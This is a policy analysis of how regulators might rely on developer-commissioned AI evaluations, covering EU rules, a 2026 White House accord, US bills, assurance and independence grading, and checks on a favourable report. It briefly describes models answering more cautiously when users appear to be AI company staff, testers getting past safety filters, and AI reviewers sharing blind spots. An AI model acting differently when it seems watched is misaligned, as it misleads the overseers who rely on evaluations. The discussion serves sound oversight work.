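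AI assessors might react in the same way, by calling every model risky or by filling their reports with qualifications. Most are also too small to pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of huge damages would deter them little more than the threat of bankruptcy. A developer could also sue an assessor who publishes something unwelcome, for example by alleging a breach of confidentiality. In its letter, the forum therefore asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for assessors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, while trying to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable. The field has few established practices, so a court would struggle to decide who had followed them.

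## What should a regulator require before relying on a commissioned AI evaluation?

A regulator can't quickly change how developers hire assessors, but it can refuse to rely on a report until it knows how the report came about. Few current rules set this condition. Most encourage or require outside assessment and leave the choice of assessor to the developer.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and reduce any systemic risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused.

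Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" alongside their own testers. Evaluators need expertise, good information security and a willingness to protect trade secrets. The developer picks the evaluator and explains its choice to the European Commission's AI Office. It can go without one if its model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. A developer that approached three qualified evaluators and hired the most lenient could still meet these conditions.

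Under Article 92 of the act, the Commission can also run its own evaluations if a developer hasn't provided enough information to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint outside experts, who must be independent of all AI providers, not just the one under evaluation. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer therefore doesn't control who evaluates the model or what the evaluation covers. But the Commission's enforcement powers over these models only began in August 2026, so it has had little time to use them.

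### The White House accord

The main American commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A developer should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

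The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it "a start".

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One could hire a firm to review controls that the firm had helped design. The other could agree a narrow scope, and customers might mistake the favourable result for an endorsement of the whole system. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies can still define the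 scope of their own oversight.

Avani Desai discloses in her article that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation, all of which would probably bring work to firms like hers. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by an auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Their commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the remedies they propose than their diagnosis, since anyone can check whether a two-page accord defines independence. Accreditation designed around established audit firms could exclude small research groups that are better at testing models. Desai acknowledges that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified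 to assess every part of an AI system.

### Bills in Congress

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026 (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would go further than the accord by licensing assessors. It defines an "audit and assessment" as a review by a licensed "independent verification organization", which would check whether a developer had complied with the law and whether its safety framework and practices were adequate. A federal centre would analyse the resulting reports.

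A licence could keep out incompetent or conflicted assessors, but if developers can choose among the licensed ones, they can still shop for a favourable one. They would have a reason to, because the draft defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", and assessors could judge that balance differently without breaking a rule. An assessor who expects the model to speed up the search for new medicines could accept a risk that a more sceptical assessor would reject. The draft also excludes risks from the federal government's own lawful activity, so even a thorough assessor could leave out some military uses.

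Three other proposals would give the government a larger role, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One is a revised FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the June draft. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026.

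If approval depended on a commissioned report, developers would have more to gain from choosing a lenient assessor. Using government evaluators would remove that choice, but developers could still influence the evaluators through the access and explanations they gave them.

### Grading how much an assessment can prove

A regulator could accept commissioned reports but give some more weight than others. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, the assessor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe a particular system. The assessor accepts less without checking at higher levels and examines the whole organisation, and at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the developer.

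In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described the first level as the best of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI. They proposed the second level, which requires more private information and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so for now a determined developer could deceive even a good assessor. This gives regulators a reason to penalise false answers.

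The levels measure the depth of an assessment, not who chose the assessor. A developer could shop for a lenient assessor and still give it second-level access. Brundage and colleagues treat independence as a separate requirement. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that assess AI and would benefit from more demand for audits.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) give independence three separate grades from 0 to 3. They designed the scheme for AI agents, including agents that audit other agents, but much of it applies to any AI assessment.

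The first grade depends on who controls the assessor. A self-review gets a 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets a 1, and a separate organisation paid by the developer gets a 2. An assessor gets a 3 only if someone other than the developer appoints and pays it and it has enforceable access rights. Accenture's work for Anthropic would get a 2, and an expert appointed by the European Commission should get a 3. METR is harder to grade. It takes no fee, but Anthropic chose it and can refuse it access, so it falls short of a 3.

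The second grade is for shared technology, which matters because assessors increasingly use AI in their work. An assessor who uses Claude to look for faults in Claude may miss the ones that Claude can't recognise. Suppose the model under review and the AI reviewer each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss 4% of faults. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, this rises to 12%. With perfect correlation it is 20%, so the reviewer catches none of the faults that the model missed.

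Adding more reviewers built on the same technology helps little. If the correlation between any two reviewers is ρ, then n of them are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five reviewers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and the total stays below two however many are added. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes.

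The third grade depends on who could have altered the evidence. An AI agent's own account of what it did gets 0, and logs the developer controls get 1. Records get 2 if an outsider would notice later tampering, and 3 if the developer couldn't have fabricated them.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An assigned assessor with no shared technology would get only a 1 if it relied on the developer's ordinary logs, because changing who pays doesn't make the records trustworthy. An internal team with tamper-proof records would also get a 1, but for a different reason, so a regulator should ask for all three grades.

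A high grade doesn't mean the assessor asked the right questions. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces only "well-attested irrelevance". For example, tamper-proof records of tests on a filtered model don't show how the unfiltered one behaves. They suggest that each important record include a statement of what it covers and leaves out. Their calculations of how many faults different audits would find use assumed values, and their scheme relies on companies being truthful about which models their systems are built on. Both schemes are too new to have a track record showing that better-graded assessments are more accurate.

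### What to ask about a favourable report

In the invented biology case, the developer approached three assessors and hired the most reassuring one, which tested only the filtered model for three weeks. The developer then cut the draft from thirty pages to twelve. Suppose a regulator receives the twelve-page version. It should demand the following, in this order:

1. The name of every assessor the developer approached, and what each one said.
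2. The fee, and any other business, investments or job talks between the developer and the assessor.
3. Every version of the scope, with dates and reasons for the changes.
4. Every request for access or time that the developer refused.
5. The full report, with each redaction marked and explained.
6. Earlier drafts, and any disagreement among the assessor's staff.
7. The results of a back-check by a team the regulator chose.

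The regulator should ask both the developer and the assessor the first six questions, and no confidentiality agreement should prevent the assessor from answering.

Suppose the regulator starts out 50% confident that the model is safe. With the pass rates used earlier (90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones), a pass from an ordinary assessor would raise its confidence to 82%. That figure holds if the developer approached only one assessor, whose record is about average. But here the first assessor called the results borderline. If assessors give that early view twice as often for unsafe models as for safe ones, the regulator's confidence should fall to 69%. The second assessor refused to give a view before testing, which is no evidence either way. If the third assessor, judging by its record, passes 95% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones, the regulator's confidence should fall again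 to 54%, barely above where it started.

An ordinary fee should lower a regulator's confidence in an evaluation only a little, because the auditors in the experiment were modestly more lenient when they worked for the company. A large follow-on contract or a pending job offer should lower it more. The regulator should mainly discount the assessor's judgement that the model gives a novice no meaningful help. It has less reason to doubt the count of successful attacks, which is harder to bias.

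Scope changes affect what the regulator can conclude. Nobody outside the company tested the unfiltered model, so the report should not make the regulator more confident about that version. If the developer had agreed to include it and then removed it after seeing poor results, the regulator should be less confident than before. A change made before any testing, because the assessor's staff lacked security clearance, would be much less worrying.

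An assessment that found nothing is less reassuring if the assessor was refused access. Suppose three weeks of testing would reveal a dangerous ability 60% of the time and eight weeks would reveal it 90% of the time. A dangerous model would then be four times as likely to pass the shorter test (40% versus 10%). Access to people may matter as much as access to documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none.

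The full report would show the regulator that testers got round the filters in 4 of 50 attempts. At that 8% success rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 57% chance of getting through at least once. The regulator should therefore become less confident in the filters, and in anything else the developer has said without evidence. If the developer had removed only the working attack methods from the report, the regulator's confidence shouldn't change. If the regulator can keep the full report secret, the developer has no good security reason to withhold it, so the regulator should assume that any missing material is unfavourable.

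Dissent is most useful when it is specific. If one tester thought the model had solved a key step in making a weapon, the regulator should examine that result instead of counting how many colleagues disagreed. It should also compare drafts of the assessment. A conclusion that became milder after the developer supplied new data may have improved, but if the developer supplied only objections, the earlier draft is probably a better guide to what the assessor found.

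The regulator should give the back-check the most weight. If the regulator was 54% confident beforehand, a pass from an ordinary assessor working independently would raise its confidence to 84%, and a fail would lower it to about 13%. The second team should repeat some of the attacks on the filters and also test the unfiltered model. If it got past the filters in 15 of 50 attempts, the difference from the original 4 would be too large to attribute to chance. The second team might be more skilled, but even then the filters would be weaker than the report implied.

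The back-checkers should also present themselves as different kinds of users. Krywko describes research by Transluce in which models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but testing from an account that obviously belongs to an evaluator could still make a model look slightly safer than it is.

These percentages depend on invented pass rates, and the answers overlap. For example, a lenient assessor may also accept a narrower scope, so a regulator that made a full deduction for each would count the same problem twice.

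### Cost, delay and secrecy

The first six demands are cheap to meet because the developer and assessor should already have the records. The back-check costs more. If an assessment costs $2 million and the regulator repeats a quarter of it, the extra $500,000 is trivial for a leading developer but equals 1% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $50 million. Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market. A shortage of assessors could be a bigger obstacle than the fee if the largest developers book them all months in advance.

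Exempting small companies also carries risk. The Great American AI Act draft counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. A start-up that raised billions of dollars, trained such a model and had not yet sold anything would fall outside the definition. It would be better to base the requirements on what a model can do and help smaller developers pay to meet them.

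Delay can make an assessment less accurate as well as more expensive. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. A regulator could reduce the delay by collecting the first six answers during the assessment and starting the back-check before the report is finished. It should reserve the fullest checks for models that might cause severe harm, and require a new assessment only when a change could affect the conclusion.

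Giving regulators full reports also means more people hold dangerous or valuable information. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality terms. Regulators could use the same arrangement.

### Should the regulator commission the assessment itself?

If a regulator chose and paid the assessor, it would not need to ask how the developer had chosen one. The Gujarat experiment gives some support for this approach, although it combined assignment with back-checks. Article 92 already lets the European Commission do this, and the SAFE AI Act would do something similar with government staff.

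A regulator that commissions its own assessments can keep them secret. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the US government and certain critical infrastructure operators 30 days of access to a model before its release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government kept its framework for these reviews confidential. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy about this, and the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework. The government has good reason to hide the exact test questions, because developers could train their models to pass them. But if the standards are secret too, nobody outside the government can tell whether it treats a favoured company more leniently.

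Expertise also limits regulators' ability to run evaluations themselves. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which few regulators could manage for several developers at once. Developers might also put less effort into finding problems if they expected the government to do it for them, and might cite the government's approval if something went wrong.

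A regulator could treat assessments commissioned by developers as the developers' own evidence, and commission a second, full assessment of the most dangerous models and of a random sample of the rest. The first assessor would not know which models would be reassessed. In the random sample, the regulator could compare the conclusions of the developers' chosen assessors with those of the assessors it assigned to the same models. If the developers' assessors kept reaching milder conclusions, the regulator would have good reason to commission more of the assessments itself.
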